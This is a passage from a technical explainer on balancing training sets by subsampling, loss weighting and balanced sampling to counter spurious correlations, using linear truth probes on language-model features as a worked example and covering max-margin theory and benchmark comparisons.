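# Balancing training sets by subsampling, reweighting and upweighting minority groups

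## What balancing a training set means and how it is done

Balancing a training set means changing how much each group of examples counts in training, so that the label is no longer correlated with some irrelevant property of the data. Practitioners do this by discarding examples from the larger groups, giving examples from the smaller groups more weight in the training loss, or sampling them more often. The choice of method matters for large networks and for the small linear classifiers that researchers fit on a network's internal features, sometimes with only a few hundred examples.

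Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these small classifiers "probes". A linear probe predicts a chosen property of an input from the features h, a long list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for that input. For a yes-or-no property, it computes a score w·h + b and predicts yes when the score is positive. Fitting the probe adjusts only w and b and leaves the network unchanged. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which should measure a temperature without changing it. They also noted that the fitting problem is convex, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. What a probe learns therefore depends heavily on its training data.

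Suppose a researcher wants a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and has 600 labelled statements: 270 long true ones, 30 short true ones, 30 long false ones and 270 short false ones. Truth is the core feature, the information that determines the label. Length is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in these data but the probe should not rely on it. The combinations of label and attribute form four groups. The short true and long false statements are the minority groups, where the correlation doesn't hold. A probe that labels long statements true and short ones false will be right on 540 of the 600 statements, so it will appear accurate.

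Length is a realistic choice of attribute. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of methods for detecting false answers from language models, found that simple statistics of answer length rivalled or beat elaborate detectors. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that language models linearly encode how much output they have still to produce. This makes a length-tracking probe plausible, although remaining output is different from the length of a statement the model reads. Negation has also been confounded with truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that a well-known truth classifier had learned something closer to "true and contains no negation". Its accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences were negated.

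*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published linear probes for truth, lying and deception on three datasets, each of which reverses the usual link between truth and another concept. In the first, the model receives a simple sum and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the instruction and the wrong answer follows it, so a probe that tracks obedience mislabels both. The other two datasets do the same for the likelihood of an answer and for the beliefs of a character the model is playing. All eight probes failed at least one test. They call for training data that decorrelates truth from such concepts. They trained their own probe with extra answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. Balancing has the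 same aim but uses existing examples, provided that someone can label the attribute.

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. A probe that tracked only length would score 90% on new statements with the same mix of groups, but 0% on short true statements. A less extreme probe that scored 99% on the two large groups and 60% on the two small ones would average 95.1%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 60% for the second probe. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made this measure central to the study of spurious correlations. The baseline in that paper and most work since is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss with no balancing.

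### Three ways to balance the 600 statements

Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. Here the smallest groups have 30 statements each, so the researcher keeps all 60 minority statements and a random 30 from each group of 270. This leaves 120 statements and discards 480, all from the majority groups. Half of the remaining long statements are true, as are half of the short ones, so length no longer predicts whether a statement is true. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) draw the subset once, before training starts, and keep it fixed in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

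Subsampling changes both the balance and the size of the training set, so either change could cause a later drop in accuracy. *Fresh in memory* (2025) shows one way to separate the two effects. The study trained probes to distinguish data used at different stages of a model's training, then tested whether simple statistics of the activations explained the probes' success. It compared probes fitted on a subset balanced for those statistics with probes fitted on a random subset of the same size. The two performed about equally well at most token positions, which was evidence against that explanation. For the 600 statements, the corresponding control is a random subset of 120, which would contain about 54, 6, 6 and 54 statements from the four groups.

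Loss weighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a weight, usually the inverse of its group's size. With n examples, G groups and n_g examples in group g, the weight is

n / (G × n_g).

A minority statement gets a weight of 600 / (4 × 30) = 5, and a majority statement gets 600 / (4 × 270) ≈ 0.56. Each group then has a total weight of 150, a quarter of the whole. The weights average 1 over the training set, so they don't change the overall scale of the loss. This matters if the researcher also penalizes large values of w, because a larger loss would make the same penalty relatively weaker. The Python library scikit-learn applies this formula in the "balanced" setting of *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight*, with classes in place of groups.

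Balanced sampling also keeps every example, but draws minority ones more often. The simplest procedure picks one of the four groups with equal probability and then picks a statement at random within it. Batches are balanced on average, though any single batch may not be. Over 600 draws, each minority statement appears five times on average and each majority statement 0.56 times. Loss weighting uses these same numbers as multipliers.

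| Group | Statements | Kept by subsampling | Loss weight | Chance of one statement per balanced draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, true | 270 | 30 | 0.56 | 1 in 1,080 |
| Short, true | 30 | 30 | 5 | 1 in 120 |
| Long, false | 30 | 30 | 5 | 1 in 120 |
| Short, false | 270 | 30 | 0.56 | 1 in 1,080 |

### The same loss on average, but not the same training

Loss weighting and balanced sampling have the same objective, the plain average of the four groups' mean losses. If the optimizer computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust w and b) over all 600 statements at each step, the two methods are identical, because doubling an example's loss has the same effect as adding a second copy of the example to the data. Li, Xu and colleagues prove this equivalence for full gradient descent in *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024).

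Most neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch. Loss weighting and balanced sampling give the same estimate on average, but the variance differs. Under loss weighting, only one draw in ten is a minority statement, and its gradient is multiplied by five. Under balanced sampling, half of the draws are minority statements, and their gradients are not scaled. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) derives the size of the difference. If a group has share f in the data and target share a, its squared gradient is multiplied in the variance by a under balanced sampling and by a²/f under loss weighting. For a minority group in the example (a = 0.25, f = 0.05), those factors are 0.25 and 1.25. If gradients are about equally large in all groups, the mean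 squared gradient of a single draw is roughly 2.8 times as large under loss weighting.

An and colleagues give an example of how this can derail training, using a single parameter θ and two groups. The first group's loss has its minimum at θ = −1 and is flat for positive θ, and the second's has its minimum at θ = 1 and is flat for negative θ. The second group should count for 60% of the loss, so θ = 1 is the better solution, but it supplies 10% of the data and so gets weight 0.6/0.1 = 6. Near θ = 1, with a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from that group multiplies θ − 1 by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. This moves θ to the other side of the minimum, twice as far away, and after a few such draws it crosses into the basin of the worse solution. With balanced sampling the weight is 1, and each draw from the second group halves the distance to the minimum.

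That example needs two separate minima, which a linear probe's loss does not have, so for probes the extra scatter mainly affects training speed and how small the learning rate must be. Li and colleagues' results in machine translation are consistent with this. They trained on language pairs of very unequal size, such as 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Sampling the small pair more often cut the variance of the gradient norm between batches from 2.25 to 0.62, and training converged faster. With enough iterations, both methods reached the same validation loss. Heavy oversampling also overfitted the small language pair sooner, because training repeated the same few sentences. A probe on 600 statements can be fitted with full gradients, and then the choice between the two methods is a matter of convenience.

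Subsampling differs more from the other methods. Averaged over all possible random subsets, it also targets the balanced loss, but a single fit uses only one subset, and the discarded statements do not affect the result. Loss weighting uses every statement, although its effective sample size (the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate) is still below 600. Subsampling and balanced sampling differ less when training is short. Idrissi and colleagues observe that a model stopped early under balanced sampling has been trained on nearly all the minority examples but only part of the majority ones. In the example, 600 balanced draws would cover almost every minority statement but only about 115 of the 270 in each majority group.

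### What different authors call these methods

The literature has no settled vocabulary, and "reweighting" is the term used most inconsistently. An and colleagues use it for weights in the loss, while Idrissi and colleagues use it for balanced sampling. Sagawa and colleagues define a loss with inverse-frequency weights and call the method upweighting, but implement it by sampling each group with equal probability, because earlier work had found that this worked better. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) note the confusion in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* and choose a third set of names.

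| Work | Discarding examples | Weighting the loss | Drawing minority examples more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | – | importance weighting, upweighting | upweighting (as carried out) |
| An and colleagues | undersampling, a form of resampling | reweighting | oversampling, a form of resampling |
| Idrissi and colleagues | subsampling (SUBY, SUBG) | – | reweighting (RWY, RWG) |
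| LaBonte and colleagues | subsetting | upweighting | upsampling |
| Li and colleagues | – | scalarization | temperature sampling |

So a claim that "reweighting fails" or "reweighting needs regularization" may refer to either method. The only way to tell which is to read the description of the training procedure, which is worth checking before comparing results across papers.

### Balancing classes or balancing groups

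The last letter in Idrissi and colleagues' abbreviations shows what is balanced. Y stands for class balancing, which equalizes only the labels, and G for group balancing, which equalizes every combination of label and attribute. Class balancing has no effect on the 600 statements, because 300 are true and 300 are false. Applied to the true/false labels, scikit-learn's "balanced" setting gives both classes a weight of 1, so the correlation with length remains. To get the weights 5 and 0.56, the researcher has to supply the four group names instead of the two labels.

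Class balancing is attractive because it requires no attribute labels. A program can label length by counting words, but for most attributes somebody has to annotate every example. When the classes are unequal, class balancing also changes the mix of groups, which can help or hurt. LaBonte and colleagues show both effects on standard image benchmarks. Waterbirds has 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and class subsampling cuts the landbirds by that factor. The already scarce pictures of landbirds on water fall from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy suffers. In CelebA, the scarce group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so class subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%, which helps.

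All of these schemes fix each group's influence in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high current loss, so a small but easy group need not receive a large weight.

### The four standard benchmarks

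Most comparisons of these methods use the same four datasets. The group counts here follow *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). The corresponding table in Idrissi and colleagues has the Waterbirds labels swapped and lists the 56 waterbirds on land as landbirds on water.

| Benchmark | Training examples per group | Total | Kept by group subsampling |
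|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on land 56; waterbird on water 1,057 | 4,795 | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | non-blond woman 71,629; non-blond man 66,874; blond woman 22,880; blond man 1,387 | 162,770 | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity 148,186; non-toxic, identity 90,337; toxic, no identity 12,731; toxic, identity 17,784 | 269,038 | 50,924 (18.9%) |
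| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation 57,498; contradiction, negation 11,158; entailment, no negation 67,376; entailment, negation 1,521; neutral, no negation 66,630; neutral, negation 1,992 | 206,175 | 9,126 (4.4%) |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds whatever the background. Bird type and background are strongly correlated in the training set, where 98.4% of the pictures with a land background show a landbird. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so researchers usually weight the group accuracies by the training proportions when they report an average. Some of the labels are known to be wrong, but most papers use them uncorrected.

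CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions an identity such as a religion, race or gender. The link between the two is fairly weak, since 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that do not. A second version of the dataset keeps the identity categories separate, so its worst-group figures are not comparable with those for the four groups in the table.

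The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, but only about 7% of all pairs contain such a word, so a classifier cannot reach high accuracy using negation alone. As with the 600 statements, class balancing leaves the dataset unchanged because its three classes are already equal in size, but group subsampling removes more than 95% of the data.

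## Why loss weights can stop mattering on separable data

Loss weighting and subsampling are both meant to minimize the balanced loss, but on separable data they can produce very different classifiers. Data are separable when some linear classifier fits every training example without error, which is usually possible when a probe has more features than there are training examples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights strongly affected neural networks early in training but had almost no effect after enough training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that discarding majority examples still worked in large models where upweighting the minority failed. The theory of linear classifiers offers an explanation for both findings.

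### Why gradient descent tends to the max-margin classifier

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let m = y(w·h + b) be the margin of an example, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^−m), which falls as m grows but never reaches zero. On separable data, some w gives every example a positive margin, and doubling that w (and b) doubles every margin and lowers the loss further. So no finite w minimizes the loss, and w keeps growing for as long as training continues, but only its direction affects the predictions.

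*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) answered this for classifiers without an intercept b. It first shows that gradient descent drives the loss to zero and every margin to infinity. When an example's margin m is large, its contribution to the update of w is roughly proportional to e^−m times its features. An example with margin 10 then contributes e^5 ≈ 150 times less than one with margin 5. When w has doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 10 and the factor is e^10 ≈ 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, have any noticeable influence. Each step then adds a positive combination of support vectors to w. Since w grows without limit, these additions outweigh whatever w contained before, so its direction becomes a positive combination of support vectors. This condition defines the max-margin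 classifier, the error-free classifier whose boundary is farthest from its nearest training examples.

After t steps, w equals ŵ ln t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The limiting direction does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum and random batches led to the same direction, but the optimizer Adam did not. Treating the intercept b as the weight on a constant feature changes the result slightly, because gradient descent then minimizes ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖² alone.

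Giving an example the weight ω changes its pull from e^−m to ω e^−m, which equals e^−(m − ln ω). A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln 5 ≈ 1.6, which matters when margins are around 2 but hardly at all when they are around 200. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that any set of weights between two positive bounds leaves both the limit and the rate of approach, 1/ln t, unchanged. The weights affect only a constant in the speed, and training is faster when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights.

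Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving a point a weight of 5 is equivalent to including five copies of it in the training set. The copies all lie in the same place, so the separating boundary with the greatest distance to its nearest point does not move. The argument fails for a weight of zero, which removes the point, and subsampling gives most majority examples a weight of zero.

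### An example with six points

Suppose a probe has two features, the first core and the second spurious. The three examples with label +1 are two majority points, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and one minority point, (2, −1). The three with label −1 are their mirror images, (−2, −1), (−1, −2) and (−2, 1). By symmetry the intercept is zero, and the three distinct margins are 2w₁ + w₂, w₁ + 2w₂ and 2w₁ − w₂.

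The shortest w that makes all three at least 1 is (0.6, 0.2). The max-margin classifier therefore gives the spurious feature a third as much weight as the core feature. Its support vectors are (1, 2), (2, −1) and their mirror images. The points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) have a margin of 1.4 and don't affect the classifier.

We now give the minority points nine times the weight of the majority points, the same ratio as for the 600 statements. Late in training, the pulls of the two kinds of support vector balance when 9e^−(2w₁ − w₂) = e^−(w₁ + 2w₂), which gives w₁ − 3w₂ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The ratio w₂/w₁ is then 1/3 − 0.73/w₁, which is about 0.19 at w₁ = 5, 0.26 at 10 and 0.32 at 50. The weights reduce the probe's reliance on the spurious feature, but the reduction shrinks toward zero as w grows.

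Deleting (1, 2) and its mirror image changes the solution. The shortest w for the remaining four points is (0.5, 0), which gives the spurious feature zero weight. Deleting (2, 1) and its mirror image would change nothing, because those points did not determine the margin. Random subsampling to one point per group removes both extreme majority points only one time in four here. The odds are better in a larger dataset. If a researcher randomly keeps 30 of 270 majority examples, each extreme example has a one in nine chance of being kept.

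### What an L2 penalty or early stopping changes

An L2 penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the average loss. When w is very long, the penalty outweighs any reduction in the loss, so the minimum lies at a finite w, where a shift of ln 9 in the margins is no longer negligible. The table shows the ratio w₂/w₁ that minimizes the penalized logistic loss on the six points, with weights scaled to average 1.

| Penalty λ | w₂/w₁ without weights | w₂/w₁ with minority weight 9 times larger |
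|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| limit as λ goes to 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last row is an instance of a general theorem. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues with proving in 2004 that the trained classifier approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) extends the proof to classifiers with an unpenalized intercept, and Xu and colleagues proved a version for weighted losses and a class of neural networks. A tiny penalty added only for numerical stability therefore does little to preserve the effect of the weights.

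Early stopping works for the same reason, since it ends training while w is still short. Byrd and Lipton pointed out that, with either remedy, the effect of the weights depends on a setting that seems unrelated to them. In the table, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 triples the probe's reliance on the spurious feature, even though the weights are the same. Readers can therefore learn little from the weights about how balanced the fit was unless they also know the penalty or the stopping rule. Xu and colleagues add that restoring the effect of the weights may not improve test accuracy, because a strong penalty also changes the margins.

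This does not fully apply to data that no linear classifier can fit, because the loss then has a finite minimum that depends on the weights even without a penalty. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study last layers with fewer features than examples. They find that weighting still works, although the best weights are larger than the ratio of the class sizes.

### When discarding data restores symmetry

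Deleting examples can change the max-margin classifier, but that alone does not explain why the classifier should improve. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give a reason based on extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest of many random draws. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the convex hulls of the two classes (the smallest convex regions that contain all their points), and the most extreme examples determine where those hulls end. A larger sample usually contains examples that are more extreme.

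In the simplest case, one feature separates a majority class of 270 examples centered at −μ from a minority class of 30 centered at μ. Both classes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and they are far enough apart that their examples don't overlap. The boundary lies midway between the highest majority example and the lowest minority example. On average, the highest of the 270 majority examples is 2.8 above its class mean and the lowest of the 30 minority examples is 2.0 below its class mean, so the boundary is about 0.4 too close to the minority class. Subsampling the majority class to 30 examples makes both distances 2.0 on average and moves the expected boundary to zero, which minimizes the higher of the two classes' error rates.

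With uniform features of the same standard deviation, the extremes cannot exceed 1.73. The average extreme is then 1.72 for 270 draws and 1.62 for 30, so the boundary is off by only 0.05 and subsampling has almost nothing to correct.

Extreme value theory sorts most common distributions into three types, and Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse two of them. For the Gumbel type, which includes Gaussian and exponential distributions, the extremes keep moving outward as the sample grows, and subsampling gives a lower worst-class error with high probability. They find no such benefit for the Weibull type, which has a finite end point and includes uniform distributions. They leave out the Fréchet type, which has heavier tails and includes the Pareto distribution. They use the term "heavy tails" in their abstract, but their proofs cover tails that statisticians usually call light.

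In the Gaussian case, the displacement of the boundary grows with the logarithm of the imbalance, but the guaranteed gap in error grows only as the twelfth root, so a ratio of 100 to 1 raises it by a factor of about 1.5. For uniform features, the theorem shows that, with a probability of at least roughly 1 in 16, subsampling does no better than using all the data. This rules out a near-certain gain from subsampling but does not prove that the methods are equally good on average.

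When classes are equal in size but the groups inside them are not, as in the 600 statements, the direction of w changes instead of the intercept. Chaudhuri and colleagues centre each group around yμ + aψ, where a is the spurious attribute (+1 or −1), μ points along the core feature and ψ along the spurious one. Within a class, the centres of the majority and minority groups are 2‖ψ‖ apart. If the extremes of the majority group are more than 2‖ψ‖ farther from their centre than those of the minority group are from theirs, the hull of the majority group encloses the minority group, so no minority example is a support vector. The max-margin classifier is then the same as it would be without the minority groups, and its spurious weight is ‖ψ‖/‖μ‖ times its core weight. Subsampling gives a lower worst-group error in this case. When the difference between the two distances is negligible compared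 with ‖ψ‖, as with uniform features, the max-margin classifier on all the data already tends to ignore the spurious feature.

The condition for full enclosure is strict. In the paper's Gaussian example, with 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples per group, it holds only if ‖ψ‖ is less than about 0.12 times ‖μ‖. The theorem therefore covers only fairly weak spurious features. Stronger ones can still tilt the classifier, as the six-point example shows, but the theorem does not quantify the tilt.

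Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested subsampling on features from a ResNet-50 image network trained on Waterbirds or CelebA. Refitting the last layer on group-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Because their theory suits low dimensions best, they repeated the test with only the four feature directions that carry about 99% of the variance, and the gains were similar (66% to 89% and 40% to 83%). Histograms of the features along these directions did not look uniform. The results fit the theory but do not isolate its mechanism, since subsampling also helps on data that are not separable, where it changes the loss being minimized. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that the effect of the tails might contribute to the gains.

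### Losses that make weights count again

Weights lose their effect because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, so multiplying the loss by a constant only shifts the margin by a constant. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent tends to the max-margin classifier for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. Weighting can therefore be repaired either by changing the margin inside the exponential or by replacing the exponential tail with a heavier one.

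Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, change the margin. Their vector-scaling loss for an example is

ω ln(1 + e^(ι − Δm)),

where ω is an ordinary weight, ι an additive adjustment and Δ a multiplicative one, and all three may differ between classes or groups. They prove that on separable data ω and ι drop out in the limit, while Δ remains. Training tends to equalize Δm across the support vectors, so halving Δ for some examples doubles the margin they receive. In the six-point example, halving Δ for the minority points requires their margin to be at least 2 while the others need only 1. The shortest w that satisfies this is (1, 0), which gives the spurious feature no weight.

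The same adjustment is harmful at the start of training. When w is zero, Δ acts exactly like a loss weight, so a smaller Δ for the minority makes minority examples affect the update less. Kini and colleagues therefore keep ω or ι in the loss to counteract Δ early on, after which Δ determines the result. They trained whole networks on Waterbirds for 300 epochs and measured worst-group accuracies of 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with only the additive adjustment, 75.4% with only the multiplicative one and 76.7% with both. The theory predicts this order, although a deep network does not satisfy its linear assumptions.

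Adjusting margins by class has a different effect from adjusting them by group. Lyu and colleagues prove that requiring a larger margin for one class leaves w unchanged and shifts only the intercept. For a margin ratio of τ, the shift is (τ − 1)/(τ + 1) times the original margin. A class-level adjustment on the 600 statements would therefore change how often the probe outputs "true" without reducing its reliance on length. Reducing that reliance requires different margins for the groups within each class.

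For unequal classes, though, the intercept can matter a great deal. Lyu and colleagues assume Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction, a condition that real features may approach only after whitening (rescaling to equalize the variances). Under this assumption, each class's scores on test data follow a bell curve. Training moves every score that would fall short of the margin exactly onto it. The minority curve lies nearer the boundary, so a larger share of its scores are moved. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a 15% minority class, this happened to more than half of the minority scores. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in features that the language model BERT computed for 6,377 movie reviews. The best margin ratio makes the error rates of the two classes equal and grows roughly as 1/√π when the minority share π is small.

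They also work out when the adjustment is necessary. Let d be the number of features, n₊ the number of minority examples, and s half the distance between the class means, in standard deviations. All three grow together in their analysis.

| Features per minority example, d/n₊ | What happens |
|---|---|
| well below s² | Both error rates go to zero without any adjustment |
| between s² and s⁴ | Minority error goes to 100% without adjustment and to zero with a suitable margin ratio |
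| well above s⁴ | No margin ratio does better than chance on average over the classes |

More minority examples or a clearer signal can therefore make the adjustment unnecessary, and too few examples make it useless.

Wang and colleagues change the tail of the loss instead. For large margins m, their loss falls as 1/m^α, up to a constant shift. When all margins double, every example's loss falls by the same factor of 2^α, so no example's share of the total vanishes and the weights still affect the solution. Among error-free classifiers of fixed length, the direction of w converges to the one that minimizes the sum of ω/m^α, where ω is each example's weight. In the six-point example, with α = 1 and the same ninefold minority weight, that direction is exactly (1, 0), which gives the spurious feature a coefficient of zero. With the same weights, the logistic loss ended up giving the spurious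 feature a coefficient one third as large as the core feature's.

Inverse-frequency weights are not always right for the polynomial loss. For two unequal classes and α = 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the weight should grow as the cube of the class ratio, so a class ten times smaller should get a weight of about 1,000. This keeps the influence of the two classes balanced throughout training. Under the same assumptions, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe, while the error of the reweighted polynomial loss can go to zero. However, typical probes are far from meeting these assumptions, because the number of features must exceed the cube of the number of examples, which means more than a million features for 100 examples.

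Their experiments with neural networks are closer to practice. They trained on a cat-and-dog dataset with a 10 to 1 imbalance and on a 2% sample of CelebA, continuing past the point where the networks fitted all the training data. On both datasets, weighted polynomial losses gave higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy (the usual logistic-type loss). Stopping early improved accuracy with both kinds of loss, but the polynomial loss was then significantly better only on the cat-and-dog data. Cross-entropy on a subsampled dataset was also a strong baseline, so subsampling is an alternative to changing the loss when a network fits its training data perfectly.

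Gradient descent approaches the max-margin limit only as 1/ln t, so in practice training stays far from it. In the six-point example, halving the effect that the loss weights still have at w₁ = 5 takes roughly 4,000 times as many steps.

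## What discarding and weighting cost when data are limited

When the data are not separable, or a penalty keeps w small, loss weighting and subsampling both minimize an estimate of the balanced loss and differ mainly in how precise that estimate is. Loss weighting uses all 600 statements, but because half the total weight is on 60 of them, its estimate is less precise than one from 600 balanced statements.

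### Effective sample size

The effective sample size puts a number on this loss of information. If example i has weight ω_i, it is

(Σ ω_i)² / Σ ω_i².

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits this formula for effective sample size to Kish in 1965. When all weights are equal, it gives the actual sample size, and multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the result.

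Under group balancing, each of the n_g examples in group g has weight n / (G × n_g), so the weights add up to n. The squared weights of one group add up to n_g × n² / (G² × n_g²) = n² / (G² × n_g). Dividing n² by the sum of these terms over all groups gives

effective sample size = G² / Σ(1/n_g).

For the 600 statements this is 16 / (2/270 + 2/30) = 216, while subsampling keeps G × n_min = 120 statements, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. The table applies the same formula to the group sizes of the four benchmarks.

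| Dataset | Kept by group subsampling | Effective sample size with loss weighting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 statements | 120 | 216 | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 224 | 652 | 2.9 |
| CelebA | 5,548 | 20,161 | 3.6 |
| CivilComments | 50,924 | 104,851 | 2.1 |
| MultiNLI | 9,126 | 27,771 | 3.0 |

The ratio cannot exceed G. Σ(1/n_g) is always larger than 1/n_min, so the effective sample size is below G² × n_min, which is G times the number of examples that subsampling keeps. The ratio is close to G only when one group is much scarcer than all the others, like the blond men in CelebA. The 600 statements have two equally scarce groups, so their ratio cannot exceed 2.

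More majority data therefore helps very little. If the researcher collected ten times as many majority statements, 2,700 in each large group, the effective sample size would rise only from 216 to 237. Adding 30 statements to each minority group instead would raise it to 393.

These figures assume that the loss has the same variance σ² within every group. The balanced loss is the average of G group means, and the mean of group g has variance σ_g²/n_g, where σ_g² is the variance of the loss within that group. The variance of the balanced loss is therefore Σ(σ_g²/n_g) / G², which equals σ²/(effective sample size) only under this assumption. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for survey weights, states the usual version of the assumption, that the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome.

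Losses on minority examples may well vary more than losses on majority examples, since the classifier tends to do worse on them. If their variance were four times as large, weighting the 600 statements would be worth 1.2 times as much data as subsampling. If it were a quarter as large, weighting would be worth 3.5 times as much. The limit of G also holds only when the variances are equal.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) warn in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that, in importance sampling, the formula's derivation involves so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a rough guide. Group balancing is simpler because the group sizes are known. Even so, the formula describes only the precision of the loss at one fixed w. How that precision affects the accuracy of a fitted probe depends on the number of features and the fitting method.

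### With unlimited data the methods coincide

Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* that subsampling and weighting are equivalent with unlimited data. If there are G groups and group g makes up a share π_g of the data, its weight is 1/(G × π_g). The group's contribution to the expected weighted loss is the product of its share, weight and mean loss. The share cancels, so the expected weighted loss is the plain average of the group losses, which is also the expected loss on a balanced subsample. This holds for any distribution of the features and any loss.

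Welfert and colleagues need stronger assumptions to calculate worst-group error. They assume that the features are Gaussian with the same covariance in every group, that the two classes are the same size, and that the two minority groups are the same size. The spurious attribute shifts both classes by the same vector, and the probe minimizes squared error.

Without balancing, such a probe depends on the difference between the two class means. Among the 600 statements, 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones are long, so this difference is the full core difference plus 80% of the length difference. Balancing removes the length term. If the core and spurious shifts are also orthogonal after accounting for the covariance, ERM has strictly higher worst-group error than the balanced methods.

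Welfert and colleagues bound the squared distance between the fitted probe and its infinite-data limit. With d features, n examples and n_min examples in the smallest group, the bound shrinks as d/n for loss weighting and as d/n_min for subsampling. Weighting's advantage may be smaller than these rates suggest, because the d/n rate applies when the group proportions stay fixed as n grows. If only the majority groups grow, the effective sample size for weighting stays below G² × n_min, where G is the number of groups, so the error cannot keep falling as 1/n.

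The simulation by Welfert and colleagues fits this reading. Each minority group had 1/64 of the data, which makes the effective sample size about 1.9 times the subsample size at every n. All methods converged at similar rates, and they suggest a tighter analysis may be possible. Subsampling had a higher worst-group error only when n was very small.

They also refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on held-out data from three image datasets, using logistic regression with a strong L1 penalty, which pushes many coefficients to zero. One dataset, CMNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose color correlates with the label. The table gives worst-group errors, with standard deviations over ten runs.

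| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.1% | 56.7% | 14.5% |
| Loss weighting | 5.4% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Subsampling | 7.0% ± 0.4 | 19.3% ± 3.1 | 9.9% ± 0.8 |

Weighting did better on CMNIST, subsampling had the lower mean on CelebA, and the two did equally well on Waterbirds, where the held-out data had no correlation between bird and background. The standard deviations for subsampling come from the random choice of subset. Weighting has a standard deviation of zero because every run used the same examples, so it does not measure how much the result would change with new data.

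Both methods also need correct group labels. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) shows that, with unlimited data, they still have the same worst-group accuracy when some attribute labels are wrong, and that this accuracy falls as more labels are wrong. Wrong labels affect small groups most. If 5% of the length labels were wrong, about 13 or 14 long true statements would be placed in the short true group and make up roughly a third of it.

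### When only minority examples reduce the error

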